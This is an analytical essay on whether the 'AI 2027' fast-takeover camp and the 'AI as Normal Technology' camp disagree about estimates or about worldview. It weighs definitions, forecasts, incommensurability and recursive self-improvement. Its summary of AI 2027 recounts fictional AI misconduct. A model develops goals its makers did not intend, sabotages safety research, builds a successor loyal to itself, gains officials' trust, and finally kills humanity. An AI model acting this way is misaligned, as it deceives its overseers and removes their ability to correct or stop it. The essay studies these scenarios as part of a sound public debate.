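# Fast AI Takeover or Normal Technology: Do the Two Camps Differ in Estimates or in Worldview?

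## The two positions and the question between them

Since 2025, much of the public argument about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world, and whether people will stay in control of it, has centered on two texts. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues (2025), is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research, then surpass people at every mental task and, in one of two endings, kill almost everyone. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University, compares AI to electricity and expects its effects to unfold over decades. The two texts came out two weeks apart in April 2025, by coincidence. The two groups have debated several times since, and late in 2025 they set out what they agree on in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

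Readers mostly ask which text is right, but they first need to know what kind of disagreement this is. The two sides might share one picture of how AI affects the world and put different numbers into it, in which case better measurement should bring them together. Or they might hold different pictures, use the same words for different things and draw opposite lessons from the same data, in which case measurement alone would not settle the matter. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at the machine learning conference ICML, leaves room for both. Narayanan told the audience that everyone now has to decide "which camp we're in, or where on this spectrum we're in", and "camp" suggests different pictures while "spectrum" suggests different numbers.

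### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a strong record, Thomas Larsen did AI safety research, Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out how events might go, and took comments from more than 100 people. The scenario uses a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent, to avoid singling out a real firm.

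In AI 2027, a company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that write code and uses them in its own research. AI 2027 measures the effect with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June and about 50 in September. It covers only better algorithms, which AI 2027 counts as roughly half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual pace, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about five times. Bottlenecks also slow the research. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of its best programmer, each working at thirty times human speed, but its research goes only four times faster because experiments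 still need computing power and extra coding brings diminishing returns.

The scenario has four milestones. A *superhuman coder*, which does the job of the best human programmer faster and cheaply, arrives in March 2027. An AI that matches the best people at all the mental work of AI research follows in August, and one that is vastly better than them in November. Superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December. Each date is based on an estimate of how long human researchers alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, shortened by the speed-up that AI provides at that point. Each milestone increases the speed-up, which brings the next milestone closer. This loop is called *recursive self-improvement*, and getting from the coder to superintelligence in nine months, as happens here, is what people mean by a fast *takeoff*.

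Meanwhile, China steals one of OpenBrain's models and stays about two months behind, so anyone who proposes stopping is told that China won't. OpenBrain's training rewards results that look good to the trainers, which leaves Agent-4, the September model, with goals that differ from the ones its makers wrote down. Researchers find circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety work, and someone leaks their memo. A committee of company and government people then votes on whether to keep using the model, and the story splits depending on the result.

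In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and the successor wins officials' trust by giving them excellent advice. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems propose a peace deal that replaces them both with one jointly designed AI, whose goals take no account of people. In mid-2030 that AI releases biological weapons in major cities and hunts down the survivors with drones. In the "slowdown" ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, goes back to models whose written reasoning people can follow, and by April 2028 has a superintelligence that appears to do what its makers want. A small committee of executives and officials controls it, and the story leaves open whether they ever give up that power.

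The team recommends neither ending. In 2026 it published its preferred scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China strike a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040.

The authors also don't claim that events will follow the story's calendar. A note they added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was their *modal*, or single most likely, year for the arrival of AI that matches people generally. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it had a one-half chance of arriving, were somewhat later. They also thought events in 2027 might unfold up to five times slower or faster. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the story is detailed because a specific forecast gives people something to examine, although a vague one is more likely to come true. A missed date therefore counts against both the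 story and the view behind it, but less against the view.

### AI as Normal Technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote this essay and an earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*, with Sayash Kapoor. They use their title to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how people should treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal, so a normal technology can have large effects. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that normal technologies have also brought financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and a dangerous early period before regulators caught up.

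*AI as Normal Technology* bases its argument on the claim that a more capable model changes nothing in the economy until someone has turned it into a product, people have learned to use the product, and organisations have reorganised around it. Narayanan has since described this process as four stages, with software as the running example. His World Bank slides of the same title list what limits speed at each stage.

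| Stage | What happens | Example in software | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers build more capable models | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Products | Companies turn models into tools | AI code editors and coding agents | A tool that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | People learn what the tools are good for | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Learning takes time, and risky uses need proof of safety |
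| Adaptation | Firms, jobs, laws and habits change | Each team makes software for its own needs | Reorganising firms and rewriting rules is slow |

The essay illustrates the gap between methods and products by comparing a board-game program with self-driving cars. AlphaZero played against itself and within hours could play chess better than any person. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more realistic trips, which produced better data, which improved the driving. That loop took more than two decades because each round on real roads could be only somewhat bolder than the last. The same gap appeared when hospitals used a tool made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already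 prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in the test data but did not help with new patients.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of early adoption from August 2024. About 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They therefore distinguish *deployment*, which makes a capability available, from *diffusion*, in which people and organisations change how they work to use it. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but in their view that is little evidence of diffusion.

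The essay argues that adaptation is the slowest stage, and its example is the electrification of factories, taken from the economic historian Paul A. David. Old factories had one big steam engine that drove the machines through belts and gears. When electricity came, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric one and left everything else in place, which gained them little. The larger gains came once owners realized that electricity could power machines anywhere on the floor, so they could arrange the machines in the order of the work, along a production line. This required new buildings, new ways to hire and train, and giving workers more say over their tasks, and each industry had to find its own version by trial and error. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, the gains hardly showed in productivity statistics.

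A better AI model does not remove limits that lie in factories, hospitals and legislatures. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they write that their argument for slow effects would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. They expect people to stay in control and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. They reject a fast takeoff and consider the common idea of superintelligence incoherent. They present their view of the future as the median outcome, give no probabilities, and leave out military AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they acknowledge that their thesis might be entirely wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

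### Who belongs to which camp

The *fast-takeover camp* thinks that AI may soon automate its own research, quickly become far more capable than humans and possibly take control. The *normal-technology camp* thinks that AI's effects will unfold over decades, like those of earlier general-purpose technologies. The two texts are the clearest examples of these positions.

A larger group shares much of the outlook of AI 2027. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, places this group among people who work on AI and AI safety and in the rationalist and effective altruist communities, and reduces its outlook to three claims: within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. The claims do not include AI takeover,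 so someone could accept all three, still expect people to remain in charge, and be only partly in the camp.

Narayanan and Kapoor report that some people who run AI strategy in various industries had been thinking along the same lines before their essay appeared. The two do not consider themselves AI sceptics. They write that their expectations for AI's effect on jobs are towards the more aggressive end of what economists in the field expect.

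Many people belong to neither camp, for different reasons. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) compares the two texts and calls AI "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. The political scientist Henry Farrell discusses both texts and proposes a third description in *Understanding AI as a social technology*. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators, objects to the word "normal". None of these three positions is a forecast halfway between 2027 and several decades from now.

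### Estimates and worldviews

Two people want to know whether they can afford the same house. Both use the standard mortgage formula,

M = P·r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n),

where M is the monthly payment, P the sum borrowed, r the monthly interest rate and n the number of payments. They would borrow $300,000 over 25 years. One expects an interest rate of 4 percent a year and gets a payment of $1,584 a month. The other expects 6 percent and gets $1,933. Over the life of the loan the difference comes to about $105,000, which may be enough for one to buy and the other to walk away. Still, their whole dispute fits on a card: 4 or 6? A written offer from a bank would end it. This is a *parameter disagreement*, in which both sides accept the same variables and the same causal structure and assign different values.

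The size of the gap between two conclusions doesn't show whether the disagreement behind it is about estimates or worldview. Because interest compounds, a two-point difference in the rate can grow into a six-figure difference in the total. Research that speeds up research also compounds, so a modest disagreement about its returns could in principle separate a forecast of takeoff in months from a forecast of no takeoff at all.

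Two sisters might disagree about their brother, who gave up a career in law to look after their father. One thinks a good life is one that a person enjoys and makes something of, and she says he threw his life away. The other thinks a good life is one in which a person does right by others, and she says he has never lived better. They know the same facts about his income, hours and moods. If they were given a careful survey of his happiness, the first sister would treat it as the answer, while the second would doubt that it was relevant. This is a *worldview disagreement*: the sides differ in vocabulary, causal structure, accepted methods or values, so no shared list of numbers captures the dispute.

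Narayanan and Kapoor describe their own dispute as one of worldview. Their essay has "the unusual goal of stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition". In their guide, they define a worldview as a set of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, tools for gaining knowledge, predictions and possibly values, all of which support one another. Their description of the dispute comes from one side and needs checking like any other claim. Real disputes also mix the two kinds of disagreement. The house-hunters may differ over the interest rate and over whether owning a house matters at all, and a banker can help only with the first.

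### Three tests

*Can one write both views in the same variables?* This is easy for the mortgage. For AI it would take a single model that includes both the speed-up of research and the time organisations need to change, and that produces something like AI 2027 under one group of settings and decades of gradual change under another. Reproducing both outcomes is not enough, because anyone can add variables to a model until it fits any result. Each side must also agree that its settings represent its view and the reasons for it.

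*Do both sides accept the same questions as meaningful?* The house-hunters both think it makes sense to ask what the interest rate will be. But if someone asks the sisters to score their brother's life out of ten for happiness, one will give a number and the other will decline, which is different from giving a low number. A survey or forecasting tournament can easily miss that difference because it records numbers. Sometimes, though, people decline only because the question is vague, and they will answer a more precise version.

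One way to tell a disagreement about estimates from one about worldview is to check whether the same evidence moves both sides in the same direction. The odds of a belief after seeing evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how much more probable the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Two people who agree on that last factor move in the same direction, however far apart they start. If one grows more confident and the other less, they disagree about what the evidence supports, which is often a sign of different worldviews. But a different estimate can have the same effect. Suppose two travellers agree that locals pick good restaurants and tourists pick bad ones. They pass a full dining room, and one wants to go in because he believes the town is full of locals, while the other wants to walk on because he believes it is full of tourists. They disagree only about the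 share of tourists.

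## The claim that the two frameworks are incommensurable, tested on the written exchanges

Narayanan and Kapoor would not expect a single number to settle their argument with *AI 2027*. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that the two sides have "very different causal understandings of how technology will impact society". This comes close to what philosophers call *incommensurable*, meaning lacking a common measure, though Narayanan and Kapoor don't use the word.

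### What Narayanan and Kapoor claim

They define a worldview as six parts that support one another. Here are the six, with examples from what the two groups have written.

| Part | Narayanan and Kapoor | The AI 2027 authors |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | People and institutions shape what a technology does | Sufficiently capable AI gets round most obstacles |
| Vocabulary | "Human ability" includes what people can do with their tools, AI among them | Comparisons set AI against people, or against the best person at each task |
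| Interpretations of evidence | A disappointing or impressive new model is weak evidence about how fast society will change | Doctors and lawyers who use chatbots without waiting for their institutions are evidence that AI spreads unusually fast |
| Tools for gaining knowledge | The history of earlier technologies | Scenarios, trend lines and probability estimates |
| Predictions | Large effects over decades | Self-improving AI within 2 to 10 years, and large effects soon after |
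| Values | The state should not limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject | People owe their children some preparation even for a distant catastrophe |

If the parts of each worldview support one another, someone who combines parts of both may end up contradicting themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a middle position can become "an internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They also think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale" than slightly wrong, and that each worldview can look obviously true to the people who hold it.

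The warning against a middle position holds for some combinations of beliefs. It is inconsistent to believe both that better AI cannot remove the limits outside AI and that superintelligence would transform the economy within a year. But someone could consistently accept the whole account of slow adaptation and expect organisations to need eight years to adapt, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect several decades.

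Narayanan and Kapoor allow a larger exception. They argue both that AI's economic effects will be slow and that people can keep AI under control, and they write that the two sets of arguments overlap so little that a reader can accept one and doubt the other. Thompson (2026) did roughly this in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He found that average growth, low unemployment and rising pay for radiologists fitted the normal-technology view, but thought AI's dangers could be far from normal. In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that their economic argument depends on how slowly organisations change, while their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. An attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change. Their claims are therefore less closely tied together than "wrong wholesale" suggests, and they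 could be right about jobs but wrong about danger.

Bundles of this kind also don't prevent comparison. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev put the same questions to three manifestos, one from people who fear extinction, one from an investor who wants faster AI, and one from critics of the industry. They asked what future each text describes, who gains and loses in it, where AI fits in the history of technology, and how much people can change its course. The answers differed sharply, but every question applied to all three texts. None of the manifestos comes from the normal-technology camp, so this is only an analogy.

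### The reply from the AI 2027 authors

Shortly before the guide appeared, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, answered the original essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Scott Alexander mainly wrote. They explain their biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor by a forecast. They expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement in the next 2 to 10 years and to come out of it so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do will no longer matter. They call this disagreement "paradigmatic", which suggests that the two views have no common measure, but someone who accepted everything the essay says about present-day AI could still disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about that date.

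Alexander and colleagues turn a difference of framework into a difference of numbers when they discuss self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight Institute essay cites the cars' slow progress as evidence that the real world sets speed limits on AI. Alexander and colleagues answer that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. They conclude that cars took so long because AI has poor data efficiency, meaning that it is bad at learning from few examples. They see no reason for data efficiency to stop improving at the human level, so they treat it "less as a speed limit than a parameter to enter into the models".

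Both arguments fit into one line. Let N be the number of real-world examples that today's systems need for the next improvement, k the number of times more data-efficient a future system is, and r the number of examples a year that safety rules and public opinion allow. The improvement then takes

T = N / (k · r)

years. If N is 10 million car trips and the authorities allow 1 million a year, it takes ten years. A system ten times as data-efficient would need one. The AI Futures Project expects k to grow a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor put their weight on r, especially for knowledge that comes from drug trials or economic policy, where each example is an experiment on people. Up to here this is a parameter disagreement.

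The formula leaves out the time people need to confirm that a system is safe. A driving system that causes one death per 100 million miles still has about a 5 percent chance of covering 300 million miles without one. So to be 95 percent confident that a system is safer than that, its makers need about 300 million miles with no deaths, however little data it needed to learn to drive.

AI 2027 could answer that nobody asks a teenager to drive 300 million miles before getting a licence. A short drive with an examiner is enough, because people generally trust how other people learn. If people came to trust AI in the same way, r would rise and they would ask for less proof. But Narayanan and Kapoor write that societies probably will not, *and should not*, allow experiments for AI development to grow quickly. "Will not" is a prediction that could go into the formula, but "should not" is advice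 about which value of r to choose.

The driving example has a weakness too. A reader who had taught adults to ride motorcycles commented under the post that learners steer correctly in ways nobody has shown them, and suggested that they already have much of the skill when they start. If so, the teenager who learns to drive in twenty hours also draws on sixteen years of moving about, and people's advantage in data efficiency is smaller than it looks from those hours alone.

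### What Kuhn and Feyerabend meant

Greek mathematicians called two lengths incommensurable if no unit fits a whole number of times into both. The side and the diagonal of a square are the standard example. In 1962 the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend both applied the word to rival scientific theories, Kuhn in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* and Feyerabend in the essay *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*. Kuhn used *paradigm* for the achievements and habits that scientists in a field share, and argued that several things change together when one paradigm replaces another.

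Words can change their meaning when one theory replaces another. Before Copernicus, a planet was a body that wandered across the sky against the fixed stars, which included the sun and moon but not the Earth. Afterwards it was a body that circled the sun. Feyerabend was concerned mainly with changes of this kind. One of his examples was *impetus*, the inner force that medieval scholars thought kept a thrown stone moving. Newton's momentum has the same value, mass times speed, but in Newton's physics a moving stone needs no force to keep it going, so nothing in his theory corresponds to impetus.

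Standards change as well. Newton gave a law for gravity but no mechanism by which one body could pull another across empty space. Many of his contemporaries thought a theory without one was not proper physics. Later physicists stopped asking for the mechanism and judged the law by its predictions.

The list of problems to be solved also changes. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped when things burned, could explain why metals resemble one another by saying that all metals contained it. Lavoisier's chemistry, which replaced theirs, explained burning much better but for a long time could not explain why metals are alike.

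Many readers took Kuhn to mean that scientists change theories without good reasons, and he spent much of his later career denying this. In a 1982 lecture he restated incommensurability as the lack of a common language into which one could translate both theories without loss. He added that translation usually fails only for a small group of connected terms, so people can compare the theories using the rest of the vocabulary. He also pointed to the term's origin in geometry. The diagonal of a square has no common unit with its side, but anyone can compare their lengths to as many decimal places as they like. Similarly, astronomers who disagreed about what a planet was could still check where Mars was on a given night.

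The change of standards fits the AI dispute best. The two sides can usually explain their words to each other, and since 2025 they have come to discuss more of the same problems, but they still differ on what a good answer about the future looks like. In his later work, Kuhn thought that someone can learn a second language without being able to translate every sentence into the first, and people learn languages mostly by talking. Narayanan and Kapoor's remarks fit this view well. They declined to answer Alexander point by point because they expected to talk past him in turn, but they said eight to ten moderated conversations over the previous year had gone well.

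### "AGI" and "normal"

People often use AGI, short for *artificial general intelligence*, for a system that can do all economically valuable tasks. In the Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object that the list of valuable tasks changes, because when a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap and people turn to other work. Suppose people earn their living from 100 kinds of task in 2025, and by 2040 AI does all of them, but people have found 50 new kinds of paid work that AI cannot do. AGI has then arrived by the 2025 list but not by the 2040 list, so two people could agree on every fact about 2040 and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

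Forecasters get around this by choosing something narrow they can check. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters there gave a 95 percent chance of parity by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor find this unsurprising and unimportant, because passing exams shows little about whether AI can replace professionals. They conclude that even after someone builds AGI, people may not know it.

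An agreed definition removes part of this dispute. The two sides could count only the tasks on the 2025 list, or they could require AI to do any new task as well. *AI 2027* uses the wider definition, under which superintelligence has to beat the best people at every cognitive task, including tasks that nobody has thought of yet. In Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025), a recorded debate, Kokotajlo gave Narayanan a definition like this and asked whether AI would meet it. Narayanan asked in return why AI that was only a little better than people would speed up the economy so dramatically, and he didn't call the question meaningless. The two men could reach this disagreement about consequences only once they had a definition to work with.

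"Normal" causes a different problem, because some readers took it to mean that AI is dull or predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that reading in the guide. They mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, which they call "a very weak claim", almost a tautology. They say that AI companions and chatbots that feed delusions surprised most observers, and they consider such surprises typical of powerful technologies. They admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but it would not have told readers that they were arguing against the idea of AI as an exception.

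The AI 2027 camp means something more specific by "abnormal". They argue that AI spreads unusually easily because it is general and resembles a person in some ways, so a lawyer can consult it much as she would consult a paralegal. Millions of people use it voluntarily, often against company policy, which nobody did with the older statistical tools. If the two sides agreed to call a technology normal when its effects take decades to work through society, they would still disagree about whether AI is normal, but they would be disagreeing about how long its effects take rather than about the word.

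A reviewer at Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend one another's work, predicts that the phrase "normal technology" will lead to "constructive misinterpretation" and thinks it can cover many different projects. That breadth may help the phrase spread, but it also makes it harder to count the people who agree with it.

Governments can change the vocabulary too. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, describes a speech at the United Nations in September 2026 in which President Trump proposed calling advanced AI "super intelligence". A week later he signed an executive order that told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the name for all AI. An American official can now use the term for a program that sorts forms, which is far from what it means in *AI 2027*. Sinha thinks that misleading words damage regulation, and recalls that the computer scientist Marvin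 Minsky called *intelligence* a "suitcase word", one that people pack with many separate abilities. Still, one sentence of explanation clears up this confusion, and neither side has to change its mind.

### Recursive self-improvement

The AI 2027 team regards recursive self-improvement as the central issue and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor said so little about it. The team calls it "our key point of disagreement, but something of a sideshow" in the pair's original essay. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that it is not a crux for them, because they think the obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the AI, so its makers cannot remove them by improving its design. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, quotes Narayanan making the same point, that recursive self-improvement would not be an exception to the usual patterns if it came.

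This looks like Kuhn's change of problems, and it arises because the two sides focus on different users of AI. The AI 2027 scenario depends mainly on fast adoption by AI companies, the government and the armed forces. The companies are skilled, lightly regulated and already use their own models, so a hospital that takes ten years to adopt a new tool does not slow their use of AI to speed up AI research. Alexander and colleagues think Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious users, when the boldest will set the pace. Narayanan told Bankless that the limits on AI's power will come from the schools, banks, hospitals and law firms that decide how to use it. On that view, what happens inside an AI company matters much less.

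Part of the disagreement disappears when the two sides compare wording. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a gradual increase in automated research was more likely than "a singular, discontinuous moment when recursive self-improvement is achieved". The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment. Its curves are smooth but become very steep. Alexander compares them to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the one next to it.

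The term "recursive self-improvement" is also unclear. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and asks what the "self" refers to. If it is a whole company, with its staff, software and chips, then self-improvement has been going on for years, since companies already use AI to build AI. If it is the AI alone, then no one has achieved it. Salvaggio notes that in May 2026 Anthropic put Claude's share of its merged code at 80 percent, which shows a lot of self-improvement by the company but is little evidence that an AI can improve itself alone.

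In September 2026, Narayanan responded to an Anthropic chart of how much of the company's work AI was doing. He drew finer distinctions between handing tasks to AI, automating those tasks, automating the whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement, and an intelligence explosion. His main precedent is software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code for many teams, but they still need engineers and ship new versions only moderately faster. He expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify precisely enough to hand over.

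AI 2027 has a similar ladder, from the superhuman coder to the AI researcher to superintelligence, with an estimated speed-up at each rung. Comparing the two ladders turns the quarrel about a phrase into specific questions, such as how much faster research goes when AI writes all the code, and how much faster when it also chooses the experiments. Each side can answer these questions, and Narayanan's answers are lower. The two sides have also moved closer on whether the topic matters. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote little about it. By September 2026 Narayanan wrote that "full RSI", a closed loop without people, is where human control could break down, and that regulators would do better to target it than the amount of computing power a company uses.

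One difference remains after the terms are defined. Narayanan and Kapoor think that better AI does not loosen the limits outside the AI system, while the AI Futures Project expects that a company with superintelligence would use it on those limits too, for example to influence officials and cut red tape. In a causal diagram, the AI Futures Project would draw an arrow from capability to the outside limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor would leave it out. One model can represent both views, because a missing arrow is the same as an arrow of strength zero, so this difference in causal structure need not be a disagreement in worldview. However, Narayanan and Kapoor also write that many of these limits are "(and should be)" outside the system. They want people to keep the arrow's strength at zero, so measuring it today would address only part of the disagreement.

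They also give recursive self-improvement more weight than their official position allows. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind. They admit that recursive self-improvement would make their thesis less likely to be right, so it is at least a partial crux for them.

### The picture of 2035

Narayanan and Kapoor report that the AI 2027 team often asks them what the world will look like in 2027. When they answer that it will look much like 2025, the team asks about 2035 or 2045 and treats the lack of a concrete scenario as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this kind of forecasting is "only a meaningful activity within [the AI 2027 team's] worldview". They don't expect technology alone to determine the future, and they think people's choices could lead to very different worlds, including the one in AI 2027.

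In the Bankless debate, three months before the guide, Kokotajlo asked Narayanan to imagine having an extra year of life to write a rival to AI 2027, and to say where the two stories would diverge. Narayanan said that choosing one scenario would mean taking a single sample from a very broad range, but he described part of one. Over the next couple of decades, he said, AI might come to write large business programs almost unaided, and software engineers would mostly talk to clients and work out what they need. Kokotajlo said that he also expected the economy of 2027 to look like that of 2025, since in his story the changes happen inside the AI companies first and reach everyone else in 2028. The two therefore agreed about most of what an ordinary person would see in 2027.

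A definition would not help with the larger request, because both sides know what a picture of 2035 is. They disagree about whether anyone can draw a useful one. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it, and they cite a forecast of AI up to 2026 that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. They call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction and that Kokotajlo conceded this. They think people can forecast capabilities better than consequences. One forecast by one author is weak evidence for that, but the claim is empirical, and anyone can test it by scoring more old forecasts.

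The AI 2027 team wants dates because policy depends on them. A government that has 25 years to prepare should act differently from one that has 200. The team could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to give a probability for transformative AI by any particular year. They had to guess 50 to 100 years from the essay's analogy to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could not have foreseen electricity. They say they don't know whether Narayanan and Kapoor would accept 25 years, or 200.

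A disagreement about probability underlies this. Narayanan and Kapoor think a probability is well founded when it comes from similar past cases, as in car insurance, or from an exact model, as in poker. They find neither for an AI catastrophe and regard the published estimates as personal judgments, which often differ by factors of ten or more. Alexander and colleagues answer that this standard would also rule out numbers for nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor had used as an example of a risk that is not speculative. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 anywhere from 16 to 40 percent. Two groups of skilled forecasters also differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. This is a good reply because it applies Narayanan and Kapoor's rule to their own example. It shows that the line between speculative and non-speculative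 risks is blurry, though it doesn't make the numbers for AI any more reliable.

Alexander and colleagues also point to economist Tyler Cowen's March 3, 2020 column about the new coronavirus. Cowen described "growthers", who extended the curve of infections and expected a pandemic, and "base-raters", who thought the world too hard to model and relied on the fact that it usually changes slowly. The two groups had different standards, much like the two AI camps, and within weeks everyone could see that the growthers had been right. Alexander and colleagues admit that they chose a case that suits them and could have chosen the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, so the example is not evidence that growthers usually win. It does show that people with different standards of reasoning can still make claims that the same events will settle.

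Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in practice. Although they decline to tell a story about 2035, they have joined several efforts to find indicators that could help decide between the two worldviews. They also want to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system that shows when agents cross important thresholds. And they have made predictions that could turn out to be wrong, for instance that AI will not clearly beat trained teams of people at forecasting elections.

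### Whether one question remains

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the camps now differ only on whether AI can come to do everything better than a person. The argument has three premises: there are some number of jobs, AI ends up doing any job that it does better than a person, and AI can do everything better than a person. The same premises apply to any new jobs AI creates, so no jobs are left. theahura allows one exception, goods that people buy because a person made them, but considers it too small to matter. theahura therefore thinks that people who resist the conclusion must reject the third premise, and has yet to hear a good reason why AI could not learn any given task, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing it and train on the recordings.

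If that were right, the dispute would be about one fact, and there would be no need to talk about worldviews. But Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the second premise. They think that law, liability, habit and deliberate choice can keep people in a job long after a machine could do it better. Economists have another objection. If computing power is scarce, it makes sense to use AI where its advantage is greatest. Suppose AI is a hundred times better than people at accounting and twice as good at looking after children. The chips will go to accounting first, and people may go on looking after children even though they are worse at it. So even someone who accepts that AI will be able to do everything still has to estimate how fast it will take over jobs and how much of it there will be.

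When the Bankless hosts asked where the two men disagreed, Kokotajlo suggested that Narayanan doesn't expect superintelligence soon, and doesn't think it would transform the economy very fast if it came. Narayanan agreed. Both points are estimates, and Kokotajlo was ready to treat them as the whole disagreement. But Narayanan added that if people keep control and use AI as a tool, better AI makes people more capable, so comparing AI with unaided humans is a mistake from the start. When Kokotajlo compared superintelligent AI to an alien species whose population doubles every six months, Narayanan replied that people would have to choose to treat AI that way, and that they don't have to.

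Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, also reads the dispute as one of degree. He thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that AI will improve more slowly and less evenly than the fast-takeover camp expects, and that its effects will come more gradually. They don't show that the camp has the direction wrong. This reading fits capabilities and the economy well, since Narayanan and Kapoor also expect large changes there. It fits the question of control less well, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their time supervising AI, while the AI 2027 authors fear that people will lose the power to do so.

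Others don't accept that jobs and speed are the right questions. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. But oliviahelens thinks the more important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did, and believes that it might. Two people could agree on every date and growth rate and still answer that question differently, much as the two sisters know the same facts about their brother and disagree about his life.

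## Whether superintelligence is a coherent endpoint

Narayanan doesn't expect superintelligence soon. Yet he and Kapoor also consider the usual idea of it incoherent, and something incoherent cannot arrive at any time. Their wording is more careful in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which calls superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined".

Superintelligence could be incoherent, impossible, or possible but too vague to plan for. A four-sided triangle is incoherent because nothing could count as one. A perpetual motion machine is a clear idea that physics rules out. Bad winters happen, but a town cannot order road salt for "a bad winter" until someone says how many icy nights that means. If superintelligence is incoherent, the two camps cannot put it in one model at all. If it is impossible, they disagree about a limit. If it is only vague,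 they need a sharper definition before they can find out whether they disagree.

### The definitions

The oldest definition of superintelligence that people still cite is I. J. Good's, quoted in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), of a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word common, defined it as "any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in "virtually all domains of interest". A machine that far surpassed everyone at everything except one narrow skill would meet Bostrom's definition but not Good's. The definition in *AI 2027* is closer to Good's because it also covers every cognitive task.

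Bostrom also described three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is fast and also thinks better than a human mind. Most arguments about whether superintelligence is possible concern the quality form, although a system can beat people at some tasks through speed alone.

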